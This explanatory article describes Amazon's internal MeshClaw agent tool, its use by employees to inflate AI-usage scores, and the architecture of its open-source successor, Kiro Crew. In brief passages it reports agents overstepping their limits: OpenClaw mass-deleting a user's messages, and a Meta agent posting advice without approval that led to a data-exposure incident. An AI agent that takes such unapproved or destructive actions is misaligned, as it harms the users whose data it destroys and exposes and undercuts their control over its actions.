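# MeshClaw, the Amazon agent tool some employees used to inflate AI-usage figures

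## What MeshClaw is and how it became known

MeshClaw is a tool that Amazon employees built for use inside the company. It lets staff set up AI agents, connect them to workplace software and leave them to work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, a MeshClaw agent can start code deployments (which put new code into live use), sort a user's email and act in apps such as the messaging service Slack. Amazon told the newspaper that "thousands of Amazonians" used the tool each day to automate repetitive tasks. In August 2026 the company released it as open-source software under the name Kiro Crew.

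Most people outside Amazon first heard of MeshClaw from a Financial Times report published on Tuesday 12 May 2026. Employees told the newspaper that colleagues were giving MeshClaw unnecessary work to raise their recorded AI use, which Amazon had begun to track on internal leaderboards earlier in the year. Fortune covered the story the same afternoon. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, called the practice "tokenmaxxing", meaning the use of AI to raise one's token count, and noted reports of similar behaviour at Microsoft and Meta. Agents use more tokens than chatbots do.

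### Models, tokens and agents

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces new text in response to the text it receives. It processes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Companies that run models commonly charge by the token, and Amazon also measured its employees' AI use in tokens. The context is all the text that the software sends to the model at one step: the user's request, standing instructions, earlier messages and any material fetched along the way. The model can draw only on its training and the context, so it cannot use an email, for example, unless the software includes the email's text.

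Suppose an employee types, "See whether anyone has written about moving tomorrow's ten o'clock meeting. If it has moved, tell the team in Slack." A chatbot with no connection to other software can't read the inbox or post to Slack. The most useful reply it can give is to ask the employee to paste in the emails, or to draft a message with the new time left blank. The employee still has to do the searching, copying and posting.

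An agent takes the same request through several rounds. At the start, the context also includes a list of tools, and instead of answering, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured request, here to search the inbox for messages about the meeting. The software around the model, rather than the model itself, runs the search if the rules allow it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The context now holds an email in which a colleague moves the meeting to eleven, so the model writes another tool call, this time to post a message in the team's Slack channel. The software posts the message, adds a confirmation to the context and calls the model again. The model then writes a line telling the employee what has happened, and because that line contains no tool call, the run ends.

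Each of those three calls to the model is a turn. The README for Kiro Crew's code uses the word more broadly. Kiro counts everything from the prompt to the final result, including tool calls, as one turn, so the whole meeting errand would be a single turn. The narrower sense is more useful for understanding token use, because the software sends the accumulated context with every call. By the end of the errand, the model has read the employee's request three times and the colleague's email twice. An agent can therefore use many more tokens than a chatbot on the same request without doing any unnecessary work.

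Agents also differ from chatbots in how they start work. The United Nations University (UNU) describes the older kind of AI as passive, a program behind a chat window that waited for someone to push a button. An agent can run in the background and start on a timer, so the employee in the example could have it run the same check every morning at eight without being at the keyboard. An agent's mistakes can also affect more people, because an agent that misreads the email gives the whole team the wrong time, while a chatbot gives only the employee a wrong sentence, which they may notice.

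### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, made this kind of agent popular. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Steinberger had built it to help "manage his digital life". Users send it instructions through a chat service such as WhatsApp, and it can manage a calendar, browse the web, shop, read files and write emails. OpenClaw's website also lists checking in for flights.

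Steinberger released the software in November 2025, and it was called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw. According to *Agents Unleashed*, it became popular in late January 2026 after a post on the technology forum Hacker News. Within a few days the project had two million visitors, and Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought separate computers to run their agents around the clock. The Financial Times dates the craze to February, when it reached a wider public.

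Parts of OpenClaw's design reappear in Amazon's tool. In OpenClaw, a central gateway server sits between the user's apps and the language model. Plain text files hold the agent's memory between sessions, including a file of rules for its behaviour and a "heartbeat" file that sets when and how it should connect to different applications. Kiro Crew also has a Gateway, a long-running process that receives requests and starts agents, and heartbeats, which repeatedly check something until its state changes. OpenClaw is free to install, but the companies that host the models may charge for every token the model reads or writes, and *Agents Unleashed* lists cost overruns among early users' problems.

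Security was a bigger problem. The agent is useful because it can access a person's accounts, but that access also makes its faults more damaging. Badly configured installations exposed API keys, the credentials a program uses to access another service. Third parties published add-on "skills" that stole data. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in late February, OpenClaw suddenly began mass-deleting messages while Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, was trying it out. *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, lists flaws that included a way to bypass the log-in check, and names Meta among the large companies that had banned the software by mid-February.

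Companies still wanted OpenClaw's capabilities. In March, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "every single company" needed an OpenClaw strategy. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* described the products that followed: Nvidia services to make OpenClaw more secure, a way to send tasks from a phone to Anthropic's office agent, and a business version of Perplexity's agent. Agents built in-house also carried security risks. Meta confirmed to Axios that one of its own agents had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee acted on the advice, causing a security incident that exposed sensitive company and customer information to staff, though Meta found no evidence that anyone had looked at it.

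Writing for Kiro in August, MeshClaw's three original builders named OpenClaw as an inspiration and said they needed a tool that met Amazon's security requirements for internal development work. The Stack calls MeshClaw an "enterprise-safe version of OpenClaw", but in May several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that they worried about the security of a tool with permission to act for its user.

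MeshClaw's builders describe it as a tool that they put on top of Amazon's own coding agent. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* calls it a variant of OpenClaw, which could suggest instead that Amazon adapted OpenClaw's code. MeshClaw is also separate from the OpenClaw-style desktop agent that Amazon sells to customers, a new version of its Quick service. OODA Loop's *Amazon debuts OpenClaw-style AI agent, makes push into enterprise software market* summarises that product's launch.

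### Kiro and Kiro CLI

MeshClaw is built on Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon introduced in July 2025. Kiro's selling point was that it planned before it wrote code. The Decoder's *Amazon launches Kiro to streamline AI prototyping* gives the example of a developer who asks for a product review system. Kiro first writes out what users should be able to do and how to tell whether each function works. It then examines the existing code, drafts a technical design, and finally lists the tasks in order. At launch, Kiro ran by default on two of Anthropic's Claude models.

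Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, made Kiro generally available on 17 November 2025 and added command-line support, as SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro into general availability with team features and CLI support* (2025) reported. The command-line version, Kiro CLI, runs the agent in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It replaced an earlier Amazon product, whose users Kiro promised in *Upgrading from Amazon Q Developer CLI* that their workflows would continue unchanged. Users can type a command to see how much of the available context the conversation has filled.

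A terminal agent of this kind suits a programmer who stays with it and gives it one prompt at a time. MeshClaw's builders wanted to start several tasks, leave, and come back to results worth reviewing. In the released version, Kiro CLI still handles requests to the language model. The Gateway around it stores memory, starts scheduled jobs, passes approval requests to the user and applies the rules. Most of the differences between Kiro Crew and Kiro CLI are in the Gateway.

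### Timeline

According to the builders' announcement, more than 39,000 Amazon employees adopted MeshClaw in less than six months. The announcement gives no starting date, but on that timeline the tool's spread would have begun in February 2026 or later, just after OpenClaw's rise.

- November 2025: Steinberger releases the program that becomes OpenClaw. AWS makes Kiro generally available, with its command-line version.
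- Late January and February 2026: OpenClaw becomes popular, and the first companies ban it.
- Spring 2026: Amazon deploys MeshClaw widely. Three people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in May that this had begun "in recent weeks".
- 12 May 2026: The Financial Times reports that some employees use MeshClaw to inflate their AI-usage figures.
- 29 May 2026: Amazon shuts down KiroRank, a leaderboard of AI use that employees had built, a date that Fortune (2026) gave in June.
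- 4 August 2026: Amazon publishes MeshClaw's code as Kiro Crew. Kiro's *Quick start*, a guide with the same date, presents it as a personal AI agent that runs on the user's own hardware.
- December 2026: AWS introduces Shared Kiro Crew, a workspace in which a whole development team uses common memory, skills and schedules, at its annual conference. CIOL's *AWS Reinvents Software Engineering With Shared AI Workspaces and Advanced Bug Detection* reports that each shared crew has its own budget, so that managers can see what it consumes.

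### The May tool and the August release

Kiro Crew's code is now public, but the MeshClaw of May 2026 was internal to Amazon, so outsiders have only press reports, a memo quoted by the Financial Times and the company's statements. These show that the tool acted on a user's behalf in other software, and that it could start deployments, sort email and work with Slack. The memo's writer also claimed that MeshClaw "dreams overnight" to consolidate what it has learned, watches deployments while the user is in meetings and sorts email before the user wakes up. This suggests that MeshClaw had some form of lasting memory, made repeated checks and worked at set hours, all of which Kiro Crew can do. But the claim is a single promotional sentence that doesn't explain how any of these functions worked.

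Many of the features Amazon described in August can't be similarly confirmed for May. The first public release notes from Kiro list ten ways to reach the agent, a store of installable apps, 137 patterns of forbidden commands and an optional feature that lets the agent press buttons and fill in fields in Mac applications. Some of these may have existed in the spring, but others may have been added in June and July, because the software was changing quickly. The builders report an average of 143 commits (recorded changes to the code) a week. If that pace held, they made about 1,700 in the twelve weeks between the Financial Times report and the release. The newspaper found in internal documents that more than three dozen employees had worked on MeshClaw, while by August its builders counted nearly 500 contributors. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is too wide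 to assume that the tool hadn't changed.

The public version has changed since August. By November, Kiro had added "bots", long-running agents that each look after one part of a user's work with their own memory and permissions.

The release is good evidence of how MeshClaw was generally built, since the builders describe a single project that was based on Kiro CLI and later renamed. It is much weaker evidence of which features MeshClaw had in May, and this matters for the dispute over token use. Kiro Crew can run a scheduled job that needs no reasoning as a plain script, which uses no tokens because it doesn't call a model. It is not publicly known whether MeshClaw offered its users that option in May.

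## Who built MeshClaw and how it became Kiro Crew

MeshClaw began as a side project. Kiro's announcement of the open-source release credits the idea to "three of us" at Amazon, who built the first version for their own use. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* names the announcement's three writers as Bolin Chen and Zezhen Xu, senior software engineers at Amazon, and Zejiang (Joe) Guo, a principal software development engineer at AWS.

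Chen, Guo and Xu give an example of what they were missing. Late on a Friday, a colleague asks an engineer for help because a service has suddenly slowed down. The engineer has seen a similar incident before and knows which measurements to check and what the logs showed last time. The fault isn't especially hard to find, but the evidence is spread across several tools, and the engineer has to open each one and carry information between them. The three wanted to hand over a job like this in a message and leave, and they say nothing available inside Amazon let them do it simply.

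MeshClaw's builders chose Kiro CLI because they already used it for coding. It also gave them a working harness, the software around the model that runs its tools and keeps track of the session. According to Kiro's *One agent, every surface*, Kiro had three separate harnesses in early 2026, for its desktop editor, command-line tool and web version. The builders could build around the command-line harness and concentrate on what it lacked.

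This account comes from a product launch, and InfoQ repeats it without adding evidence. The Financial Times article from May supports the part about MeshClaw being an in-house tool inspired by OpenClaw, but it doesn't mention three founders or a side project. By then the term "side project" no longer fit, because Amazon was deploying the tool widely and citing it as an example of how it encouraged teams to experiment with AI.

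### How colleagues' additions made it grow

Other employees began to use the tool, and some added features they needed, which everyone else could then use. Many additions were small fixes or unusual cases that only someone doing that particular job would have thought of. Kiro's builders believe that much of this work would otherwise have stayed in a backlog. The contributors weren't all engineers. Some users who praise the tool also helped build it. Akim Akimov, whom Kiro quotes on its product page as spending less time "chasing tickets", is on the project's list of contributors.

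By Kiro's figures, the nearly 500 contributors in August were about one for every eighty employees who had adopted the tool. The Financial Times counted a little over three dozen in May. That count was probably so much lower because fewer people had joined before the tool spread further, and because Kiro seems to include anyone who contributed a change, however small, while the documents may have listed only a regular team. Amazon hasn't published monthly figures that would show how much each reason matters.

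The README that Kiro published with the code thanks several hundred contributors by name or username, including Chen, Guo and Xu. The list can't confirm the total, because it includes Amazon employees only if they agreed to public recognition, and it also includes outsiders who have contributed since the release.

Kiro's announcement also credits the contributors with 597 updates. The product page lists 567, so one number is presumably a typo. Kiro doesn't define an update, but if each had a single author, 597 would be about 1.2 per contributor, which would fit the builders' description of many people adding one thing each.

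Amazon's average of 143 commits a week is harder to check. Over six months, it would come to about 3,700 commits, but a copy of the public repository from early August contained only 1,794. Amazon may have left some internal history out of the public code, or the average may cover a shorter period. Neither figure measures how much the changes improved the software, since a commit can be a new feature or a corrected spelling mistake.

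Muhammad Ishaq, chief technology officer of the software company Nextbridge, told InfoQ's readers that the tool had grown "without a mandate", and took this as a sign that it solved real problems. But Amazon had a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week. The Financial Times doesn't report that anyone had to use MeshClaw, but the target gave employees a reason to try it. The target doesn't explain as well why employees contributed code to MeshClaw, because they could meet it without doing so.

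### When the work began

Amazon hasn't given a date for the first version. The builders' figure of "less than 6 months" means the tool didn't spread before February 2026. Amazon was already deploying it widely by early May, so it most likely started in February or March.

This inference could be wrong by some weeks. The three engineers used the tool before their colleagues did, so they may have started writing it in late January, and the six months may run only from when others could install it.

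### The claim that employees built it to waste tokens

Another story about MeshClaw's origin, that employees built it to waste tokens, is almost certainly false. The Cool Down, an American environmental news site, published a version that traces back to the Chosun Daily, a South Korean newspaper.

The Financial Times described an existing tool that some employees misused. None of the people it quoted said MeshClaw was created to waste tokens, and the internal memo in the article promoted the tool for ordinary office work.

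The line under the Financial Times headline says that MeshClaw "enables employees to delegate jobs to AI agents and climb company's AI leaderboard". A reader could mistake climbing the leaderboard for the tool's purpose. The article later says that more than three dozen employees worked on MeshClaw, so a retelling that combines the two details could wrongly claim that dozens of employees built a tool for cheating.

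Details also changed when the report was retold in other languages. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Amazon* (2026), a Greek version published the day after the original, changed "more than three dozen" to "over 30", and its headline accused employees of lying about their AI use. It still correctly described MeshClaw as an internal product for automating work. *AI 많이 쓰면 일 잘할까?* (2026), published in June by another South Korean newspaper, Dong-Ilbo, also described the tool correctly, as an in-house agent that handled jobs such as sorting email and that staff then overused to raise their token figures.

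The dates alone can't disprove the story, because Amazon began tracking token use on leaderboards earlier in 2026, perhaps around the time the three engineers began their project. The builders also have an interest in saying their software had a respectable origin. But the Financial Times had no such interest, and its sources criticized how colleagues used the tool.

The software is also far too elaborate for a tool meant only to use up tokens. A short script that repeatedly sent Kiro CLI the same request would have been enough. There would have been no need to connect it to email and Slack, or to persuade dozens of colleagues to work on it.

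### The open-source release

Kiro published the code on 4 August 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software. The first public version was 0.1.2. The builders say they released it because colleagues' contributions had improved the tool and they hoped outsiders would improve it further. They also thought people should be able to inspect and change a program that has access to their code.

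Kiro Crew has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products, as long as they keep the required notices. The licence doesn't make the language models free or open. At launch, Kiro Crew worked only with Kiro CLI, and users had to sign in to Kiro to reach a model. Kiro Crew had no separate accounts, which is what "no account to create" meant in the first release notes from Kiro.

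A steering committee of maintainers, listed in a file in the repository, runs the project and decides what enters the official version. Its first members were all Amazon engineers from Kiro and AWS, though the builders say that trusted outsiders may join later. The licence allows anyone who disagrees with the committee to publish a modified copy.

To propose a change to the software, an outsider copies the code, edits it, runs the project's tests and opens a pull request, which others can review before the maintainers accept it. Larger proposals about the project go through the same process, so the arguments and decisions are public. People who don't write code can report bugs, ask for features or try early versions. Kiro publishes a daily build of the newest, untested code, a more settled "Insider" version, and a stable version for everyone else.

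Kiro also promised that its engineers would respond to every report and pull request, which has become a large job. A demonstration on the product page, recorded after Kiro added bots, shows 1,468 open issues in the repository, 316 of them from the previous week, with nearly twice as many feature requests as bug reports. It doesn't show how many issues came from outside Amazon, so it is better evidence of activity than of a large independent community.

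### What later versions changed

Kiro Crew had reached version 0.13.0 by the end of November. Some of the early changes adapted the Amazon tool to the computers and apps that people outside the company used. The first feature release, which Kiro described in *Persistent Browser Mode, Eight New Apps, and Windows Support*, included several hundred fixes and a desktop program for Windows. Its setup stopped asking every new user for Slack credentials. Version 0.4.0 added installers for more kinds of Linux and let users reach their agent through WhatsApp, iMessage and the office app Feishu.

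Version 0.3.0 let users send a second request before the agent had finished the first, and ran the two in parallel. Kiro's *Crew Mode, a Built-in Agent Browser, and Wider Platform Support* also reported that the delay at the start of a conversation had fallen from about 7.4 seconds to 0.35. A later version added a "conductor", an agent that divides a large goal into pieces, starts a session for each one and checks the results. The same release let administrators apply one security policy to every installation in a company.

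Franzen reports in *AWS launches agentic AI Kiro bots with memory* that the bots that followed in early November were generally available from the start and could coordinate other agents. In December, AWS extended the idea to whole teams with Shared Kiro Crew. Inside Amazon, employees had shared improvements by changing MeshClaw's code. CIOL reports that in a shared crew, one developer's feedback can improve the agent's work for the rest of the team without anyone editing the software.

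Kiro also began collecting more information about how people use the program. The August release sent one anonymous signal a day, with a random number for the installation and four technical details such as the version. Since version 0.13.0, the public build also sends Kiro product measurements unless users turn this off.

The largest design change was to the choice of agent. Kiro had replaced its three harnesses with one, called Kiro Agent. Kiro Crew already communicated with Kiro CLI through the Agent Client Protocol, a public standard for connecting an agent to the program a person uses to control it. Other agents can use the same standard, so Kiro Crew didn't have to depend on any one agent. In version 0.11.0, Kiro made Kiro Agent the default for anyone who hadn't chosen a harness and stopped including Kiro CLI in the desktop program. People who had chosen Kiro CLI could keep it.

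Version 0.13.0 let each bot have its own harness. It also added an experimental setting, off by default, that lets a main conversation delegate work to agents from Amazon's competitors, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The builders had said in August that they would welcome connections to other companies' coding tools, even where these didn't suit Kiro's product plans. By default, new installations of the desktop program now run a different harness from the one on which Chen, Guo and Xu built MeshClaw.

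## How the software turns a request into actions

Every request to Kiro Crew starts as a message that a person writes in one of several apps. The Gateway adds background material to the message and passes it to an agent session. The session runs Kiro CLI, which calls the language model, carries out the tool calls the model requests, and returns the answer. This design was published in August 2026, and parts of it may differ from MeshClaw's design in May.

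### From the message to the Gateway

The desktop app, the browser dashboard and the command line connect directly to the Gateway, often on the same computer. Slack messages travel through Slack's servers. As Kiro's *Slack* explains, the Gateway opens the connection to those servers itself, so the user's computer doesn't need a public address that strangers could also reach.

The Gateway then checks who sent the message. In Slack, it compares the sender's member ID with the owner's and silently drops messages from anyone else. Without that check, a colleague who found the bot could give orders to a program with access to the owner's accounts.

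Some requests start when a user clicks a button in an App, which Kiro's *Apps* describes as an installable package that can combine dashboard pages with agents, skills, scheduled jobs and connections to other tools. One of the launch examples lists a product's optional features and has buttons for jobs such as diagnosing a fault. An App's code can send the Gateway the name of an agent and a written task, and collect the result later.

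Next, the Gateway opens a new session or resumes an old one, and adds material that the user didn't type. Kiro's *Memory* lists what a session starts with: the date, some fixed rules, the user's preferences and current projects, summaries of recent work, past corrections and any earlier messages in the thread. The parts with a size limit can total about 132,000 characters, or more than 20,000 English words. A new user's session would contain far less. Later messages bring smaller additions, such as up to eight short notes about related past events.

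The Gateway also adds a list of skills, which are text files of instructions for particular kinds of work. The sample in Kiro's *Skills* is for deployments, with instructions to run the tests, check the staging environment (a copy of the service for trial runs), and then use the team's deployment script. To save space, the list normally gives only each skill's name, description and location, and the model can request the full text if a skill looks relevant. The model may therefore not read a useful skill if its description is vague. Users can avoid this by marking a skill as "always-on", which puts its full text into every eligible session.

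Each session also has a configuration that sets its model, standing instructions and tools. The default configuration in Kiro's *Agents* lets the agent read and write files, run commands on the computer, browse the web and use any connected service.

### From the Gateway to Kiro CLI

The Gateway sends the prepared message to Kiro CLI through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), the open standard that connects an agent to the program controlling it. ACP lets code editors work with AI agents without a custom integration for each one, according to Kiro's *Agent Client Protocol (ACP)*. In Kiro Crew, the Gateway takes the editor's place. Kiro CLI runs in the background, and the two programs exchange short structured messages through the channels a terminal program normally uses for typed input and printed output.

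The Gateway can start a session, load an old one, send a prompt or cancel a run. Kiro CLI sends back a stream of updates containing the model's text as it arrives, the name and status of each tool call, and the results. The dashboard can use these updates to show what an agent is doing before it has finished. If a tool call needs approval, Kiro CLI sends a request to the Gateway, which passes it to the user.

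ACP reached version 1.0 in June 2026, according to Kiro's account of the new harness. Kiro CLI had adopted the protocol earlier in the year, so MeshClaw could have been using it when the Financial Times published its report in May, but Amazon hasn't said whether it was.

### The loop between the model and its tools

Kiro CLI now puts together the context for the first call to the model. The best public evidence of how it did this before May is *The Turn Anatomy*, an apparently machine-written April 2026 walkthrough of its source code. Each request contained a long background message, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. Kiro CLI presented the background as something the user had typed and added a ready-made reply in which the assistant promised to take it into account.

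Some of the tools the model can call, including those for editing files and running commands, are part of Kiro CLI. Others come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside tools to an AI agent. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, often for one service such as Slack, and gives each tool's name, description and required inputs.

Users don't have to name the tool they want, because the model chooses one from the tool descriptions, as Kiro's *Integrations (MCP)* explains. Kiro Crew comes with two MCP servers, one for scheduled jobs and one for functions such as sending messages and starting subagents. Despite the similar names, ACP connects the Gateway to the agent, while MCP connects the agent to its tools.

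As in the meeting errand, the run normally ends when the model answers without another tool call. Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt Turn* lists four other endings: the run reaches its limit on tokens or model calls, the agent refuses to continue, or the user cancels. A run can end normally even if the answer is wrong or nobody needed the work done, because the protocol doesn't check for either.

Long runs can fill the context. By default, Kiro Crew replaces older material with a summary when the context is 70 per cent full. This lets the run continue, but the summary may leave out a detail that matters later, such as the exact wording of an error message.

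### What leaves the user's computer

The Gateway, Kiro CLI, the saved conversations and the memory files all sit on one machine, which can be a laptop or a remote server that the user controls. The language model runs elsewhere, so anything that enters the context leaves the machine with the next model call. If an agent opens a log file to look for an error, for example, the lines it reads go to the model. The statement in Kiro's first release notes that conversations, memory and files "stay on your disk" is therefore true only of the stored copies.

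Kiro sends these requests to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs language models. According to Kiro's *Data protection*, AWS may store prompts and responses, and how it uses them depends on the type of account. For example, it may keep a free user's inputs for up to 60 days to detect abuse, and it doesn't use business customers' content to improve the product. The companies that make the models don't see the prompts. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock runs copies of the models in accounts those companies can't access.

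Those terms apply to customers, and Amazon hasn't said what rules applied to its own employees' prompts in MeshClaw. Data also leaves through connected tools, so if an agent posts a summary in Slack, Slack receives it regardless of the arrangement with the model's host.

### Running several sessions at once

Each dashboard tab is a separate session with its own context, history and record of approvals. Each Slack thread is also a separate session by default. An engineer can have one agent investigate a fault while another writes tests in a second tab, and neither receives the other's conversation.

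Sessions share long-term memory, which Kiro distinguishes from the live context of a conversation. If the engineer finds an error in a dashboard tab and then asks about "that error" in a new Slack thread, the agent there may fail to identify it. The engineer can continue the same conversation in Slack by linking the tab to a thread, and the Gateway then copies messages between the two.

Sessions have separate conversations, but their agents all work on the same machine. Some sessions have their own Kiro CLI process, while others share a process that keeps their conversations apart, as Kiro explains in the README. Two sessions in the same project folder could edit the same file, and one could undo the other's work.

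A user who messages a busy agent can either queue the message until the current run ends or "steer" the agent by adding the message to that run. After an hour without activity, the Gateway closes the session but keeps the conversation so that the user can resume it. If the Gateway can't process a message that arrives while it is restarting, it later prompts the sender to resend it instead of acting on it automatically. This is sensible for software that can start deployments, since the request may be out of date by then.

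### An example: the failed deployment

The Stack quotes Matt Garman, the head of AWS, as saying that Amazon staff used the tool for tasks including on-call work and investigating incidents. In an invented example of that kind of job, a team has connected its deployment system through an MCP server and written a skill about deployments. An engineer opens a new dashboard tab and types, "Find the failed deployment, identify the likely cause and post a summary in Slack."

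The Gateway receives one sentence and sends Kiro CLI a much longer text, including the list of skills and a note from memory that the engineer works on the billing service. The request doesn't name a service, so the agent relies on the note to choose one. If the engineer moved to another team last week and the note is out of date, the agent will still investigate billing and may well find a failed deployment there.

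Kiro CLI adds the list of tools and makes the first model call. The model returns a tool call to open the deployment skill, and the skill file's text goes into the context for the second call. The text includes an instruction to check production, the live service, before staging. The second call produces a request for the day's billing deployments. The MCP server returns two failed deployments, one in staging at 13:40 and one in production at 14:10.

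The model could have chosen the wrong tool here. A tool with a similar description might list test builds instead, and its output would be just as well formatted. An error message would do less harm, because it would go into the context and the model could try something else.

After the third model call, the software requests the log of the 14:10 deployment. The tool returns only the last hundred lines, which repeat that the new version failed its health check, an automatic test of whether a service is responding. The failed check is a symptom, but a model could wrongly attribute it to a network fault and stop there. In this run, after the fourth call, the software requests the earlier part of the log, which shows that the program stopped during startup because the setting for the database's address was missing.

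In the fifth call, the model receives the useful part of the log and produces a summary, along with a tool call to post it in the team's channel. Kiro CLI passes the tool call to Kiro Crew's messaging tool, and Slack returns a confirmation. Even with the right log, the summary can include details that aren't in it. The log shows that a setting was missing, but not who removed it or why, and the model may fill that gap with a plausible guess. It could also pick the wrong channel.

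The sixth call produces a short reply to the engineer with no tool call, so Kiro CLI reports a normal ending and the Gateway displays the reply in the dashboard. The run would have ended the same way if the summary had wrongly named the network as the cause. Each model call builds on earlier results, and no separate step in this run compares the summary with the log. The engineer can compare them because the dashboard shows the tool calls and their results. The agent can edit a Slack message that its own bot posted, but by then a colleague may have acted on the mistake, as happened at Meta.

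### How this matches the May reports

The published design easily accounts for two of the abilities reported in May, acting in Slack and starting deployments. The user can give the agent instructions through Slack, and the agent can also post there. An agent that can run commands needs little else to start a deployment if the team already has a deployment script, as in Kiro's sample skill.

Email is harder to match to the public code. Kiro Crew had no ready-made Gmail connection until version 0.12.0, months after the Financial Times report, and that connection is read-only. An agent can use it to tell someone which messages need an answer, but gets a permission error if it tries to label a message or draft a reply. MeshClaw must have reached employees' email in some other way in May, perhaps through an MCP server built inside Amazon. The public code doesn't show whether that connection could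 move and answer messages or only read them.

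## How it keeps working when the user is away

The Stack reports that Matt Garman listed three ways Amazon staff used the tool: on-call duty (shifts in which engineers respond to faults at any hour), investigating an incident spread across several code repositories, and preparing a morning brief before anyone had logged on. All three are easier if an agent can start or continue work without a new message from the user. The Gateway can do this because it keeps running after a conversation ends, but its computer has to stay on too. A job set for 3 a.m. won't run on a laptop that is shut down, so people who want work done at night can install the Gateway on a server.

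In May, MeshClaw may have lacked some of the features below, or had cruder versions of them.

### Scheduled jobs

The morning brief is a scheduled job. An engineer can ask in chat to get a summary of open work every weekday at nine, and the agent creates the job by calling a scheduling tool. Jobs can also run at a fixed interval or just once. According to Kiro's *Cron & scheduling*, the Gateway opens a session at the set time, gives the agent the saved instructions, and sends the result to Slack or the dashboard. By default, it adds a small random delay so that many jobs don't start together. A recurring job continues until someone pauses or removes it, even if no one reads the results.

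Each run has 30 minutes by default, and the user can allow up to 24 hours. The Gateway stops a run that goes over the limit and records a timeout. After a failure, it waits before trying again, and it can pause a job that fails several times in a row. The user can set how many failures trigger the pause or turn it off. The dashboard can open a new chat containing the end of the failed run's output so an agent can look for the cause.

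If the Gateway is off at nine, the engineer doesn't get that day's brief. The Gateway doesn't make up every missed run when it restarts, so a week of old briefs won't arrive together. Interrupted runs are riskier because the Gateway has no record that they finished and may start the job again. A second brief does little harm, but a job that had already started a deployment could start another.

Recurring jobs reuse one session by default, which helps a daily brief point out what has changed since yesterday. A job that only checks whether a website is working doesn't need a growing record of earlier checks, and the user can have it start a new session each time. Another setting, "minimal context", leaves out most of the stored background.

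### Jobs that don't call a model

Some scheduled jobs don't need a language model. One of Kiro's examples checks free disk space every ten minutes. A standard command prints the answer, and the Gateway can run that command directly without using any tokens. If the user instead tells an agent to check the disk, the model uses tokens to request the command in one call and report the same result in another.

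Kiro Crew has three types of scheduled job. An agent job sends written instructions to a model, a script job runs a program saved in a file, and a command job runs a terminal command. According to Kiro's launch announcement, jobs that need no reasoning run without a model call, but the documentation leaves the choice of job type to whoever sets up the job. A supplied skill can review past runs and recommend a script, but it never changes a job on its own. Someone who describes a simple check in plain English may therefore end up with an agent job without noticing.

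A script can't always replace the agent. It can count the pull requests waiting for review, but it can't easily judge which one is urgent. The two can also work together, with ordinary code checking for changes and the model dealing with them. Kiro's *Workflows*, updated in November, describes pull-request watches that call the model only when there is something to act on, such as a failed test or a reviewer's question.

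### Heartbeats and webhooks

Schedules are less useful when nobody knows when something will happen. An engineer who wants to hear when a deployment finishes can ask for a heartbeat, and the agent adds the request to a text file. Every 60 seconds, the Gateway reads the file and runs all the checks in it at once. When a condition is met, it notifies the user and removes that item. If a check fails, it puts the item back and tries again a minute later.

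Kiro gives no limit on these retries. If an engineer asks to be told when the tests pass on an abandoned pull request, the tests may never pass, and the heartbeat will continue until someone removes it. The newer pull-request watches avoid this problem by ending when the request is merged or closed.

It isn't clear whether every heartbeat check calls a model. The instructions are in ordinary English, which suggests a model has to interpret them. But Kiro's product page, *Keep work moving*, says heartbeats keep the agent informed "without polling", meaning without repeated checks. That fits a 60-second check only if ordinary code does the checking and the agent starts work when something changes.

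Another system can start the work by sending a webhook, a message that one program sends to another over the web when something happens. For example, a monitoring system could detect a fault at two in the morning and send the Gateway a request to examine the logs, along with a secret code that authorises it. The Gateway checks the code, starts an agent session and sends the findings to the on-call engineer, who still has to get up but may have a likely cause to start from.

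The Gateway runs up to six webhook sessions at once, which may be too few when a large outage sets off dozens of alarms. Each session ends when the agent finishes or after ten minutes, though the sender can ask for up to about an hour. The dashboard lists recent calls, including rejected ones. Kiro doesn't describe an automatic retry, so the sender may have to resend a failed request.

### Nudges toward an unfinished goal

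An agent's run can end normally while the larger goal is still unfinished. If an engineer asks an agent to look after a deployment, the run might end with a report that the deployment is half complete. A feature called autonudge sends the instructions again after the conversation has been idle for a set time, such as five minutes. The model then checks the deployment again with the earlier results still in its context.

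The loop ends when the agent calls a stop tool or the user takes over with a new message. After a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, the software tries again without counting a failure. Other failures count toward an automatic pause, and a successful check resets the count. According to Kiro's later documentation, such loops can run for at most seven days, a limit an operator can raise to thirty.

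Autonudge works best for goals with a clear end, such as a deployment, which either finishes or fails. An agent told to keep improving documentation could find something to change at every nudge, long after the changes had stopped being useful.

### The task runner

The task runner handles projects that may take many hours. The user writes a specification. In Kiro's sample, the task is to rewrite a service in another programming language without changing how it behaves. A model divides the work into steps, each with conditions it must meet. Each step runs in a new session that receives the specification, the user's stored memory and a summary of the code changes so far.

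When the agent finishes a step, the task runner tests the result. If the tests pass, it saves the change with Git, a program that records versions of code, in a separate copy so that the user's own files stay unchanged. A second agent session then reviews the change by reading the altered code rather than the first agent's description of it. If the reviewer rejects the change, the task runner undoes it and tries the step again. An ordinary agent run, like the one in the failed-deployment example, has no such review.

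A step gets up to three tries before a model revises the plan, and the run fails if two revisions don't help. A run can have at most 50 steps. If the same error occurs three times, the software treats it as a loop and marks the step as failed. It warns the user after an hour without activity, and after two hours it resets the session and tries to recover.

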